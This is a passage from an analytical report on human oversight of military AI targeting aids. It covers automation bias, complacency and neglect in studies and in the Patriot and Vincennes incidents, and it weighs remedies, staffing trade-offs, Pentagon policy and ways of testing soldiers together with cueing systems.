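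According to the review, complacency occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't remove it. Training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, which also affects experts and occurs in teams as well as individuals.

Two kinds of error can result. An error of omission is a failure to act because the aid gave no cue, such as leaving a tank unreported because no box surrounds it. An error of commission is acting on a wrong cue, such as firing at a tractor because the aid boxed it. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues use this difference to separate complacency from automation bias. They look at the automation's first failure after a long run of correct behaviour, and treat the response to missing advice as a sign of complacency and the response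 to wrong advice as a sign of automation bias.

Errors of commission can arise in two ways. When the aid wrongly marks a tractor as a target, a commander may accept the cue without looking, or may look, see something that resembles a tractor and still trust the software over their own judgment. Making commanders look would help only in the first case.

### Monitoring with other work to do

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

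For some people, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine caught substantially fewer of its failures than people with the changing one. But when monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and changes in the routine's reliability made no difference.

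People seem to have fallen into a habit of not checking the routine when its reliability was constant, and changes in reliability kept the others from forming that habit. The single-task result shows that the failures were easy enough to see. Fatigue or a simple vigilance decrement can't fully explain the misses, since neither requires a second task. Average reliability probably doesn't explain them either, because the changing routine spent half its time at each reliability level.

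Acceptance trials that give operators nothing else to do may overestimate how well they will monitor the aid in a turret, where they also have to handle a radio and a robot.

### When checking less is sensible

An operator with a good aid and other urgent work ought to check the aid less, so infrequent checking is not always the fault that "complacency" implies. An operator who examined every unmarked rock in the valley would get no benefit from the aid and would neglect the road. A missed target doesn't prove complacency, because even an operator who checks at the ideal rate will find some targets late.

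A simple model gives a standard for comparison. Suppose the aid misses *m* targets per second, and each look at the unmarked part of the scene takes *c* seconds. Let *K* be the number of seconds of the gunner's time that one second with an undetected target is worth. If the gunner looks every *τ* seconds, looking costs *c*/*τ* per second. A missed target waits half an interval on average before the gunner sees it, so the delay costs *mKτ*/2 per second. The total is smallest when

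*τ* = √(2*c* / *mK*).

In the armoured vehicle example, the aid missed two targets an hour. If a look takes ten seconds and *K* is 5, the gunner should look about every 85 seconds. With an aid that misses a quarter as many targets, the best interval doubles to 170 seconds, so the gunner would be right to look half as often. Looking only every ten minutes would be too little with either aid. The model assumes that a look always finds the target and that the target stays in place. *K* is a matter of judgement, and a more dangerous valley raises it and shortens the interval.

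Another sign of complacency is that a gunner who has learned that the aid does badly in fog looks no more often when fog comes down. If nobody told the gunner about this weakness, the problem is a lack of information rather than complacency.

By this standard, the 1993 experiment is suggestive but not decisive, because it mainly measured how many failures people caught. A firm diagnosis would also need a record of where they looked and a figure for how much each missed malfunction mattered compared with steering.

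### Patriot in 2003

The US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system automates more of its crew's work than an aid that draws boxes around possible targets. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew.

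The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. The system engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot fired on a friendly aircraft about once in 20,000. Yet the two shootdowns made up 18 per cent of its engagements, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. The share was this high because threatening missiles were so rare compared with friendly sorties. A low base rate had the same effect on the valley's boxes.

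It also gave crews little chance to learn from experience. About 60 Patriot units were deployed for about 30 days, so there was roughly one shot at a friendly aircraft for every 900 days of a unit's service, and almost every crew could have gone through the war without seeing such a shot.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how the second shootdown happened. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and later studied the accidents for the Army. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any shot. They left the system in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

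The system then reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later traced the false track to radar interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director meant only to prepare the launchers, but the subordinate units were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found the F-18 instead and destroyed it.

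Over-trust only partly explains what happened. The director either didn't know or didn't remember what the system would do once a launcher was ready, and a sceptical person could make that mistake too. The crews also had little evidence they could use to challenge the system. The Defense Science Board found that the electronic equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and that a Patriot battery could be very much alone, with weak links even to its own headquarters. The Board cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

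Still, the Board and Hawley agree that the Army had taught its operators to trust the software. Hawley adds that after the 1991 Gulf War the Army cut training and used less experienced crews because it mistakenly believed that automation needs less expertise. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had for 12 years trained mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had weakened. Hawley had warned about automatic mode in 1992, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the Board and the briefing support much of his diagnosis.

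An Army board judged that the tactical director had enough evidence to stop the interceptor in flight and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew Patriot's authority to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to ask permission, so the rule made Patriot unusable. No more missiles came, but if they had, this response to over-reliance could have killed people by keeping a working defence from firing.

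### The Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to the summary of the Navy's investigation in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, the airliner was climbing slowly in a civilian air corridor. The crew misinterpreted correct data from Aegis, the ship's combat system, and concluded that the aircraft was descending at the speed of a fighter.

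Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, cite the case as one in which Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its answer. The official account doesn't go that far. Adm. William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the aircraft would have remained "unidentified, assumed hostile" even without a crewman's mistaken report of a military identification signal. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Crowe also said that the false report of a descent came after the captain had received permission to fire, 20 to 30 seconds before the launch. Aegis had the correct altitude and speed, but it did not display an "airliner" identification that the crew could have rejected.

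There is also no sign that the crew distrusted Aegis in general. They were fighting Iranian gunboats under severe stress when they mistook the aircraft for an F-14. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports Crowe's statement that the captain never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft was not taking part in the battle. In signal detection terms, he would fire unless something proved the aircraft harmless, and the numbers that might have proved it were wrong when they reached him.

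The Patriot crews acted on a false track, and more doubt about the display might have saved the F-18. The Vincennes crew acted against correct data, and the airliner's passengers needed the crew to believe the display. General advice to trust the machine more, or less, would have been right in one case and harmful in the other.

### Do cadets follow bad advice less than civilians?

Kahn and colleagues tried to measure both errors in future officers. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. Everyone in the public group had attended university and was 25 or younger.

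People had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wing and the shapes of its wing tip and tail. They had seven or ten seconds, and part of the aircraft was hidden. After they answered, they usually received a recommendation and could change their minds. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the survey described this source as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. Recommendations were right or wrong at random.

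The main results come from the easier pictures with AI advice, in which people could see enough to work out the answer themselves.

| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of trials where it was wrong (adjusted for age, sex, practice score and views of AI) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
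| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Correct answers in practice, without advice | 77% | 52% |

The second row is the most useful. When the AI was wrong, it misled the cadets less than half as often as it misled the public, a difference of about ten percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence intervals don't overlap (4.4 to 12.1 for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 for the public).

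Kahn and colleagues call the third row algorithm aversion, the rejection of good advice from a machine, and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias. That conclusion looks wrong. The cadets' figure is 229 out of 516 trials, and the advice should have been correct in only about half of the 516. If all 229 were rejections, cadets would have turned down nearly nine in ten correct recommendations, even though most of them could do the task well unaided. The count makes sense only if it includes cadets who already had the right answer. The study therefore provides little evidence about neglect.

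It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Another possible explanation is that the public scored little better than chance during practice, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. However, practice scores didn't predict who would follow wrong advice once the analysis allowed for other differences, which counts against this explanation. The groups also took the survey three years apart, which could account for some of the difference. Cadets switched their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an algorithm, so the test may measure how people take advice in general. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, which is sensible if the description is true.

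The pictures had a time limit, but the cadets had no other task, and the survey took a median of 12 minutes. These conditions resemble the part of the 1993 experiment in which monitoring was the only task and complacency disappeared. The cadets also had to look at every picture and answer before seeing any advice, so they could not make an error of omission. A gunner sees the box first, may be on the radio, and can leave the rest of the valley unexamined. The rate for a busy crew may therefore be well above 8.3 per cent.

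### Good advice that nobody takes

The U.S. Army's *Most people overlook artificial intelligence despite flawless advice* (2019) gives more direct evidence of neglect, although the experiment it describes did not involve targets. Participants played an online game based on the prisoner's dilemma, choosing in each round whether to cooperate with the others or betray them. An AI offered a recommendation in every round, but players had to open it themselves. Some versions of the AI always recommended the best move, and others were designed to make errors.

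Players disagreed with the AI in two-thirds of their decisions, however many errors it made. If they had chosen between the two moves at random, they would have disagreed only about half the time, so they must have been following strategies of their own. Players who said they were more familiar with the game used the AI less, and those who claimed high familiarity did significantly worse than those who claimed less.

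Players did not agree with the AI more often when it gave reasons for its advice. Among the self-declared experts, the reasons reduced awareness of what was happening in the game, which James Schaffer, the Army scientist who described the results, took as a sign of complacency. The least competent players were also the most likely to say that they trusted the AI, so a questionnaire about trust would have been misleading about them.

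The two-thirds figure shouldn't be applied to gunners, because opening the advice took effort and losing a round harmed nobody. The finding about errors matters more to a designer. If soldiers never open the advice, they can't discover that it has become more accurate, so improving the algorithm won't persuade them to use it. The aid needs to put its cue where the gunner is looking, and the unit needs to show soldiers how their unaided results compare with the aid's.

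### What reduces these faults

Giving the task back to the operator from time to time is one of the better-supported ways to prevent complacency. The abstract of *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes this method as well understood from experiments. For example, a gunner could search one sector without the aid's boxes for ten minutes in every hour. The aid could keep running in the background, interrupt if it detected an immediate threat, and afterwards show what it and the gunner had each missed. The crew would have less help during those ten minutes, so this should be done in a quiet period.

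Practising with failures also has some experimental support. In a 1993 experiment, people caught more of an automated routine's failures while its reliability was changing. That doesn't show that a week of training with a faulty aid will keep a crew alert for months with a good one. The benefit has to last, because nobody would deliberately degrade an aid in combat. After 2003, the Army added incidents like the two shootdowns to Patriot training and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. Hawley reports that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script. He attributes this to training that was still too short and relied too much on drills. Failures in training should therefore vary, or crews will learn to recognise only the ones they have practised.

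A warning alone is weak protection against over-reliance. The students who chose correctly only 13 per cent of the time when an arrow was wrong had all been told that the arrows could be wrong.

Judging before seeing the aid's answer should reduce errors of commission, because the operator has to look at the evidence first. Respondents in Kahn and colleagues' survey judged first, and wrong advice still changed some of their answers. The survey had no group that saw the advice first, so we can't tell how much the order helped. Judging first defeats the purpose of the aid in detection, since the gunner would have to search the whole valley before seeing a box. A practical version would show the box without a label, let the gunner decide what is inside and only then reveal the aid's classification. This adds a few seconds, which a crew facing an attack drone doesn't have.

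Explanations have the least consistent record. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) found that describing the AI's training data and known biases reduced automation bias in some studies, while similar information had no effect in others. Showing people evidence against a recommendation made them consider it longer in some studies but only added to their workload in others. They attribute these inconsistencies to poorly described tasks and too little testing with intended users. Much of this research concerns people who analyse tables of data, whereas a gunner has only seconds to interpret an image. Until someone tests explanations with crews, a sharper image of the object is probably a better use of the screen.

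Holding crews accountable could either reduce over-reliance on the aid or increase it. Michael Hay, an Army psychologist, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that commanders may follow an AI because doing so protects them from blame. A commander who wrongly overrules it looks reckless, while one who wrongly follows it can claim to have used the best tool available. Punishing bad outcomes would strengthen that motive. A unit could instead hold crews accountable for how they checked the cue, by asking who looked at the object, with which sensor, and what they saw. Hay also describes NASA experiments in which flight crews with an electronic checklist followed wrong automated cues more often, and talked less before deciding, than crews with a paper one. Asking one crew member to state the evidence aloud might restore some of that conversation, though Hay reports no test of this.

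Planted test targets are better for finding these faults than for correcting them. A planted target that the aid leaves unmarked reveals errors of omission, and a false cue reveals errors of commission. Planting targets also makes them more frequent, which may keep people searching, but bursts of frequent targets in earlier experiments also produced more false alarms. False targets are dangerous in a live weapon system, as the F-18 case shows, because an interceptor launched at a missile that wasn't there hit a real aircraft. Planted targets should therefore be used only in training or in a feed from which nobody can fire.

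Rotating the person who watches the aid with the driver or another analyst every half-hour breaks up a long watch, and the newcomer may notice what the last person had stopped checking. But each handover loses some knowledge of the scene. Moving people to new jobs every year or two is harmful if they leave just as they learn when the aid fails. Hawley says Patriot operators still didn't stay in their posts long enough to become truly proficient.

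### Signs in the operating logs

The share of cues an operator accepts is the easiest figure to take from a log, but it can mislead. In a hypothetical example, two gunners each receive 100 cues, 80 of them right, and each accepts 80. The first accepts 76 right cues and 4 wrong ones. The second accepts 64 right and 16 wrong, which is 80 per cent of each kind, and so isn't distinguishing right cues from wrong ones. A supervisor needs to know which cues were right, at least for a sample reviewed afterwards.

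| In the log | Complacency | Automation bias | Neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at unmarked areas | Become rare, and stay rare when the aid gets worse | May be normal | Frequent, as if there were no aid |
| Handling of cues | May be normal | Quick acceptance, even of doubtful objects | Late or never opened |
| Wrong cues | Often rejected after a look | Mostly accepted | Mostly ignored, along with right ones |
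| Planted targets without a cue | Often missed | May be missed if the operator takes silence as an answer | Found about as often as without the aid |

The same operator can both over-rely on the aid and neglect it. The sleep-deprived undersea operators, for instance, accepted some wrong circles and rejected some correct ones in the same session. Their responses stayed the same even as their trust ratings fell, which is another reason to prefer logs to questionnaires.

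Overload can look like neglect, because a gunner with too many cues also leaves some unopened. To tell them apart, the supervisor should compare busy and quiet periods. If the gunner opens nearly every cue when the queue is short, the problem is the number of cues, and encouraging the gunner to trust the aid won't fix it. If cues go unopened even in quiet periods, the supervisor should check the aid's precision before blaming the gunner, who may have correctly learned that most of the cues are false.

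Eye-tracking is the best way to record how often a gunner looks at unmarked areas, but few vehicles have it. A rough substitute is to count how often the gunner zooms or turns the sensor away from the boxes. This count misses scanning done by eye in the wide view, so a low count is a reason to test the gunner with a few uncued targets in the next exercise before judging them complacent.

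## Deciding which work and which checks stay with people

If a gunner opens nearly every cue in quiet periods but leaves many unopened in busy ones, the busy periods involve more work than one person can do. The unit can then cut the work, add people, give some of the work to software, or stop having a person check every cue. The last option is the most disputed, because that check may be all that prevents an attack on the wrong object.

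### What each remedy gains and costs

The table applies the earlier queue calculation to several remedies for an operator who monitors six feeds, each producing 13.5 cues an hour, and takes 40 seconds to check each cue.

| Change | Average time to clear a cue | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 seconds | |
| Drop two of the six feeds | 100 seconds | Nobody watches a third of the area |
| Merge duplicate cues, if they make up a third of the total | 100 seconds | The software may merge two real vehicles into one |
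| Let software dismiss a third of the cues | 100 seconds | Nobody sees the targets it wrongly dismisses |
| Add a second operator, with three feeds each | 73 seconds | One more person |
| Add a second operator, with all six feeds shared | 50 seconds | One more person, and both must know all six scenes |
| Check the most urgent fifth of the cues first | 84 seconds for those, 479 for the rest | A target ranked too low waits about eight minutes |

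Three of the changes give the same delay because each removes a third of the cues, but they lead to different errors. A unit that drops two feeds knows which ground it has stopped watching and can send a patrol there, whereas if software wrongly dismisses cues, the missed targets could be anywhere.

Taking other duties away from the operator can help just as much. In the earlier example with 18 radio calls an hour, removing the calls would cut the average delay from 300 seconds to 120. But automating a duty saves less time if somebody has to supervise the automation. Gunners in Joyner's study found almost as few targets when they supervised a self-driving robot as when they steered it themselves.

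Merging cues can also strengthen the evidence behind them. Douglas Matty, who directed the Army's Artificial Intelligence Task Force, described this approach to Breaking Defense in 2021. The machines share their data before cueing the soldier. If radar, an infrared sensor and a camera all indicate a tank in the same place, it is much less likely to be an inflatable decoy, and the soldier gets one well-supported cue instead of three weak ones.

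Ranking changes which cues wait but not the amount of work, so the average delay in the last row of the table is still 400 seconds. Matty's group wanted to rank reports partly by how unexpected they were, which information theory measures in bits as −log₂ of the probability. A report with a probability of one in two carries 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in 1,000 carries about 10. A possible enemy commando team behind the headquarters would therefore reach a person even if the evidence was ambiguous. But sensor errors can be surprising too, so a ranking based on surprise alone could put the strangest false alarms at the top.

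### Sharing checkers between crews

Suppose two crews each have one person checking cues, and both checkers are busy 90 per cent of the time. Sometimes one has several cues waiting while the other has none. If they share a single queue, a cue never waits while either of them is free. For two people who share a queue, the average time to clear a cue is

*T* = *s* / (1 − *ρ*²),

where *s* is the average time per check and *ρ* is the share of time each person is busy. With 40-second checks, the average falls from 400 seconds to 211. If four crews pooled four checkers, it would fall to 119 seconds, although each person would do as much work as before.

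The gain from pooling checkers can disappear if they take longer over unfamiliar scenes. A crew's own gunner knows that the warm shape by the barn is a generator, but a checker in another vehicle has to work that out. If two pooled checkers are busy 90 per cent of the time, two more seconds per check would cancel nearly all the benefit, and four more would raise the average delay to 37 minutes. If they are busy two-thirds of the time, they could take almost seven seconds longer per check before they did worse than two separate checkers.

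Pooling cues suits headquarters analysts better than vehicle crews. Analysts can look at the same map and ask one another questions, whereas crews would depend on a radio link that an enemy may jam. A crew facing an attack drone also can't wait for an answer from elsewhere. Crews might still send less urgent cues to a pool and keep those that indicate an immediate threat.

### Help that switches on when the load rises

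An operator may need help for only ten minutes of a busy hour. Adaptive automation takes over some tasks when the operator's workload rises and returns them when it falls. This keeps the operator in practice and reduces the complacency that comes with constant help.

*Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Rauffet, 2021) lists conditions for such a scheme. The operator must have several tasks, the demand must vary, and the software must be able to do some of the work. The designer also needs a trigger, which could be a drop in the operator's performance, a physiological sign of strain, or an event such as a breakdown.

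In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser (2009) used people's performance to decide when to turn on automation. People identified targets in images from a drone, planned routes for ground robots, answered messages and reported changes on a busy display. Some worked without help, and others always had automatic target recognition for the drone images. In the adaptive condition, the target recognition came on only if the person missed too many changes on the display.

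Constant and adaptive help both improved situation awareness, lowered workload and led people to notice more changes, but adaptive help did significantly better on workload and noticing changes. This is good evidence for adaptive help, but its trigger would be awkward in a vehicle. The software can detect that a gunner has missed a change only if the gunner has to report each one, and reporting takes time.

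Rauffet describes an experiment in which software adjusted its help to signs of strain in the operator. Twenty-four people controlled a simulated swarm of drones, searching for vehicles, reading messages and moving drones between zones. The software estimated their workload from physiological signals and behaviour. When workload was high (level 4), it made unread messages and zones without drones flash. When people were overloaded (level 5), it also marked possible targets from unread messages on the map, sent drones to empty zones and carried out some inspections itself.

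Participants detected a larger share of the vehicles, handled messages better and spent less time at level 4 than people in an earlier experiment without the help. They did not neutralise significantly more vehicles or spend significantly less time in overload. Judging by the statistics, the two experiments involved different people, so differences between the groups may explain some of the results. The same workload estimate was used to switch the help on and to measure its success. The estimate depended partly on behaviour, which the help changed, so a lower reading may not mean that people felt less strain.

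Rauffet's explanation for the lack of improvement in overload is that people who find more vehicles have more vehicles to deal with. Dealing with the extra vehicles can therefore take up the time that an aid saves in the search.

The timing may also have contributed, because the strongest help began only once people were overloaded. Suppose two cues arrive each minute and an operator can check 1.5. After ten minutes, five cues are waiting. If help then halves the arrivals to one a minute, the operator needs another ten minutes to clear the backlog. Starting the help after five minutes would halve both the backlog and the time needed to clear it. It might be better to trigger the help with a forecast of the load, such as a warning that the drones are about to cross a ridge, than to wait for signs of strain.

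A designer also needs separate thresholds for switching the help on and off. If help starts at 80 per cent utilisation and stops at 79, it may lower the load, switch itself off, and come back on a minute later. Stopping at 60 per cent instead would prevent most of this. The crew must also be able to see which tasks the software is doing. The Patriot shootdown of the F-18 shows how dangerous it can be when a weapon is not in the operating mode its commander thinks it is in.

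### Aids that follow the operator's eyes

An eye-tracker gives a more specific trigger because it can show what the operator has not looked at. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) tested this with 25 students, most of them in military training. Each student acted as a mission commander protecting a convoy, while three simulated operators flew drones ahead to look for missiles. The student watched several large screens, moved drones between areas and decided when to stop or reroute the convoy.

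When something important changed, the system displayed a message, changed a colour or made a box flash only if the student did not look at the relevant area within three seconds. Each student did one run with this help and one without it. The score depended on the convoy's remaining health (50 per cent), the time taken (35 per cent) and the reporting of late strikes (15 per cent).

Scores were significantly higher with the aid (*F* = 7.19, *p* = 0.013), but only among students who did the run without it first. Jei and colleagues suggest that the aid works best for people who already know the task. A simpler explanation is practice. Let *A* be the gain from the aid and *P* the gain from having already done one run. Students who got the aid second improved by *A* + *P*. For those who got it first, the difference between the aided and unaided runs was *A* − *P*, which was close to zero. If so,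 the aid helped both groups, by about as much as one practice run.

It is less clear how the aid helped. Eighty-eight per cent of the students said they hadn't noticed the cues. They spent no more time looking at the message area with the aid than without it (a median of 4.7 seconds against 6.1, a difference that could be due to chance). They looked at the convoy's health bar for less time with the aid, but that was one of two significant results among 16 comparisons of eye data, and chance would produce about one. After an interruption, students took a median of seven seconds to make a complex decision with the aid and 11 without it, but this difference was not significant either.

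The aid also counts anything a person has looked at as noticed. Twelve of the radiologists who missed the gorilla in the lung scan had looked straight at it, so a system like this would not have warned them.

*Attention Allocation Aid for Visual Search* (Deza, Peters and colleagues, 2017) describes an aid that used eye-tracking to tell people when to stop looking. Eighteen people searched simulated aerial video for a person and judged whether that person had a weapon. The aid estimated how close they were to the best accuracy they could reach on each image, based on the time spent, the number of eye movements, and how visible a target would have been from where they had looked. When all three measures were high enough, a red "Explore" sign changed to a green "Move On". Anyone who pressed the space bar too early briefly saw a map of cluttered areas they had not yet searched.

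| Deza and colleagues: averages | Without aid | With aid |
|---|---|---|
| Search time per image | 2.88 seconds | 1.94 seconds |
| People found | 96.4% | 96.9% |
| Weapons found | 89.4% | 92.4% |
| False alarms for weapons | 8.2% | 7.2% |
| Images completed in 20 minutes | 54 | 58 |

The accuracy differences could all be due to chance, so the aid apparently saved time without causing more errors. The size of the saving is uncertain, because the paper also gives the average difference as 0.31 seconds, which doesn't match the table. People completed only about 7 per cent more images. Each image took them about 22 seconds, and searching was a small part of that. They spent the rest on steps such as rating their confidence, so a quicker way to answer might have saved more time than the eye-tracker.

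Half of the images contained a person, but real surveillance targets are rare, and people tend to stop searching for rare targets too soon. Deza and colleagues argue that their model can allow for rare targets, but they did not test this. They also suggest combining the model with a target-marking aid, so that it could warn operators who check only the marked objects. That may be the model's most valuable use for a gunner, but it would require measuring how visible real targets are in real terrain. Deza and colleagues needed two preliminary experiments to get those measurements for simulated images.

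### How much time does the human check cost?

Matty told Breaking Defense that keeping a person in the loop was "not a huge time sink". He said the mission had gone faster in the Army's trials because the software sent the operator only the information needed for the next action and held back false detections. He gave no times or error rates. But Col. Pickler thought the 1,500 targets a day projected by the Army would be too many for people to handle.

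The two officers may both be right, because Matty was talking about one check in a filtered stream and Pickler about all the work on every target. If a single headquarters post, staffed around the clock, had to approve all 1,500 targets in a day, it would have 58 seconds for each. That is enough time to confirm that a picture shows a tank on open ground, but far too little to find out whether civilians live in the building next to a target.

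The check Matty describes is quick partly because the software has already filtered what the operator sees. The operator can reject a bad cue but can't retrieve a target the software withheld. Somebody therefore needs to review a sample of the withheld detections, which adds to the work.

Kahn and colleagues cite legal scholars who worry that the person will approve targets in name only. Among them, Dorsey and Bo warn that operators could become passive recipients of the software's output, and others argue that this could undermine compliance with the laws of war. Kahn and colleagues reply that the fault usually lies with people rather than the software, unless their procedures tell them to follow its recommendations without thinking.

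They also think early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that recommends targets, were probably wrong to say that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. They say its use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, commanders exercised an important part of the human judgement when they set that level for many targets at once. Carefully checking each target afterwards can't fully make up for a badly chosen level, because the reviewer will have too many errors to catch.

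An approval record alone can't show whether a human reviewer is catching errors. In a hypothetical example, software recommends 1,000 targets, 50 of them wrong. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of the errors lets 20 through, while one who approves everything lets through all 50. In both cases the unit could truthfully state that a human approved every target it attacked. The unit would have to plant known errors in an exercise to measure how many its reviewer catches.

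A unit can use the same test to find which checks it could drop. A second reviewer who also catches 60 per cent of errors, and judges independently, would cut the remaining errors from 20 to eight. But if the second reviewer sees the same picture and knows that a colleague has approved it, the number may stay close to 20. Dropping that second check would then save time and let few extra errors through. Giving the second reviewer different evidence, such as a map of friendly units, would be better still.

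Whether a person should check a step also depends on what would follow from a mistake. If software points a second camera at the wrong object, the unit loses a few seconds, so a person need not approve that step. Because a shot can't be taken back, a unit short of people should move them from the early steps to the last one before harm occurs, and give them enough time to say no.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

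The Pentagon's main policy on this subject is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which dates from 2012. According to the U.S. Department of War, the January 2023 version requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. People who authorise or operate these weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, and the weapons must have performed well under realistic conditions.

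In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) points out that the directive doesn't require a human in the loop, although officials often cite it as if it did. Judgement can be "appropriate" without a person approving each shot. Allied wording is similarly flexible. The Cove, an Australian Army publication, quotes Britain's standard as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A designer can't work out from any of these phrases how many seconds a gunner needs or what the screen must show.

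It is also unclear how far the directive covers software that only recommends targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right, and that this would require a new definition.

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Defense Secretary that a rushed revision could weaken testing and human judgement and so lead to friendly fire. He also asked how the new version would guard against bad targeting recommendations from decision-support software. The deadline was 3 September, so a designer should check whether a new text has replaced the 2023 requirements.

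*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes an April 2026 revision of targeting doctrine that anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The change would matter a great deal for a busy crew, because a person who must approve a shot can prevent it by doing nothing, while one who monitors has to notice the error and intervene in time. The 1993 experiment on complacency found that people with other work to do are bad at this kind of monitoring.

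### Human review in Maven and Talon

The Maven Smart System combines sensor data and uses computer vision to help American staffs identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that the 18th Airborne Corps used it to match, with 20 people, a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. In the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used it to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

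These are large gains in staff efficiency and speed, but they show little about the human check. A hundredfold cut in staff could mean that software took over searching and paperwork while people kept the important judgements, or that some checks disappeared. Telling which happened would require data on how long reviewers spent on each target, how often they rejected one and how many errors they missed.

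Even less is public about Project Talon, a V Corps system that analyses data in an artillery headquarters and recommends targets. *AI on the Frontline* (Blanco, 2026), an Army video report on a March 2026 exercise at Fort Knox, says the training programme ensures that a soldier always makes the final decision. Training soldiers to question a recommendation doesn't guarantee that they will have the time or evidence to do so. It would be more informative to know whether the system can proceed without a soldier's approval, and what the soldier sees before giving it.

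Such details may be hard to obtain even inside the Pentagon. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their project after deployment. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office overseeing responsible use had filled only three of its ten posts by February. If nobody monitors a system in use, its reviewers could gradually stop rejecting anything without their commanders finding out.

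## Testing a cueing system with soldiers

Many of the worst faults in a cueing system arise when a soldier uses the aid while doing other work. A designer can therefore test the algorithm and the soldier separately, find nothing wrong with either, and still field a system that makes the crew perform worse.

### The person, the aid and both together

A test needs to score the soldier alone, the aid alone, and the two together on the same scenes. If the pair does no better than the soldier alone, the aid isn't worth carrying. If the pair does worse than the aid alone, the soldier's check adds more errors than it removes. The aid's score is easy to get because engineers can run the software on recorded video at several thresholds and count its hits and false alarms.

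In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) describe a test of this kind, partly funded by the Army's night-vision laboratory. They asked 140 students and online workers to click on every tank in pictures of grassland, first without an aid and then with six simulated aids of different reliability. One group's aids left some tanks unmarked, while the other group's marked every tank but also some houses.

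The second kind of aid would have found every tank on its own, but people using it missed more tanks than they had without any aid, even when it made fairly few errors. They were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as people whose aid left tanks unmarked. They also spent less time on each picture as the false marks increased, and the researchers suspect that they gave up. Comparing their score with the unaided score shows that this aid did harm, while comparing it with the aid's own score shows that they were overlooking tanks the software had already found.

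The design may have exaggerated the harm. Marked houses replaced tanks, so the pictures for the worst of these aids contained nine tanks instead of 36, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Everyone also saw the unaided pictures first, so the effect of the aid can't be separated from the effects of practice and boredom. A better test would keep the number of targets constant and have half the soldiers start with the aid.

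### Making the trial resemble the job

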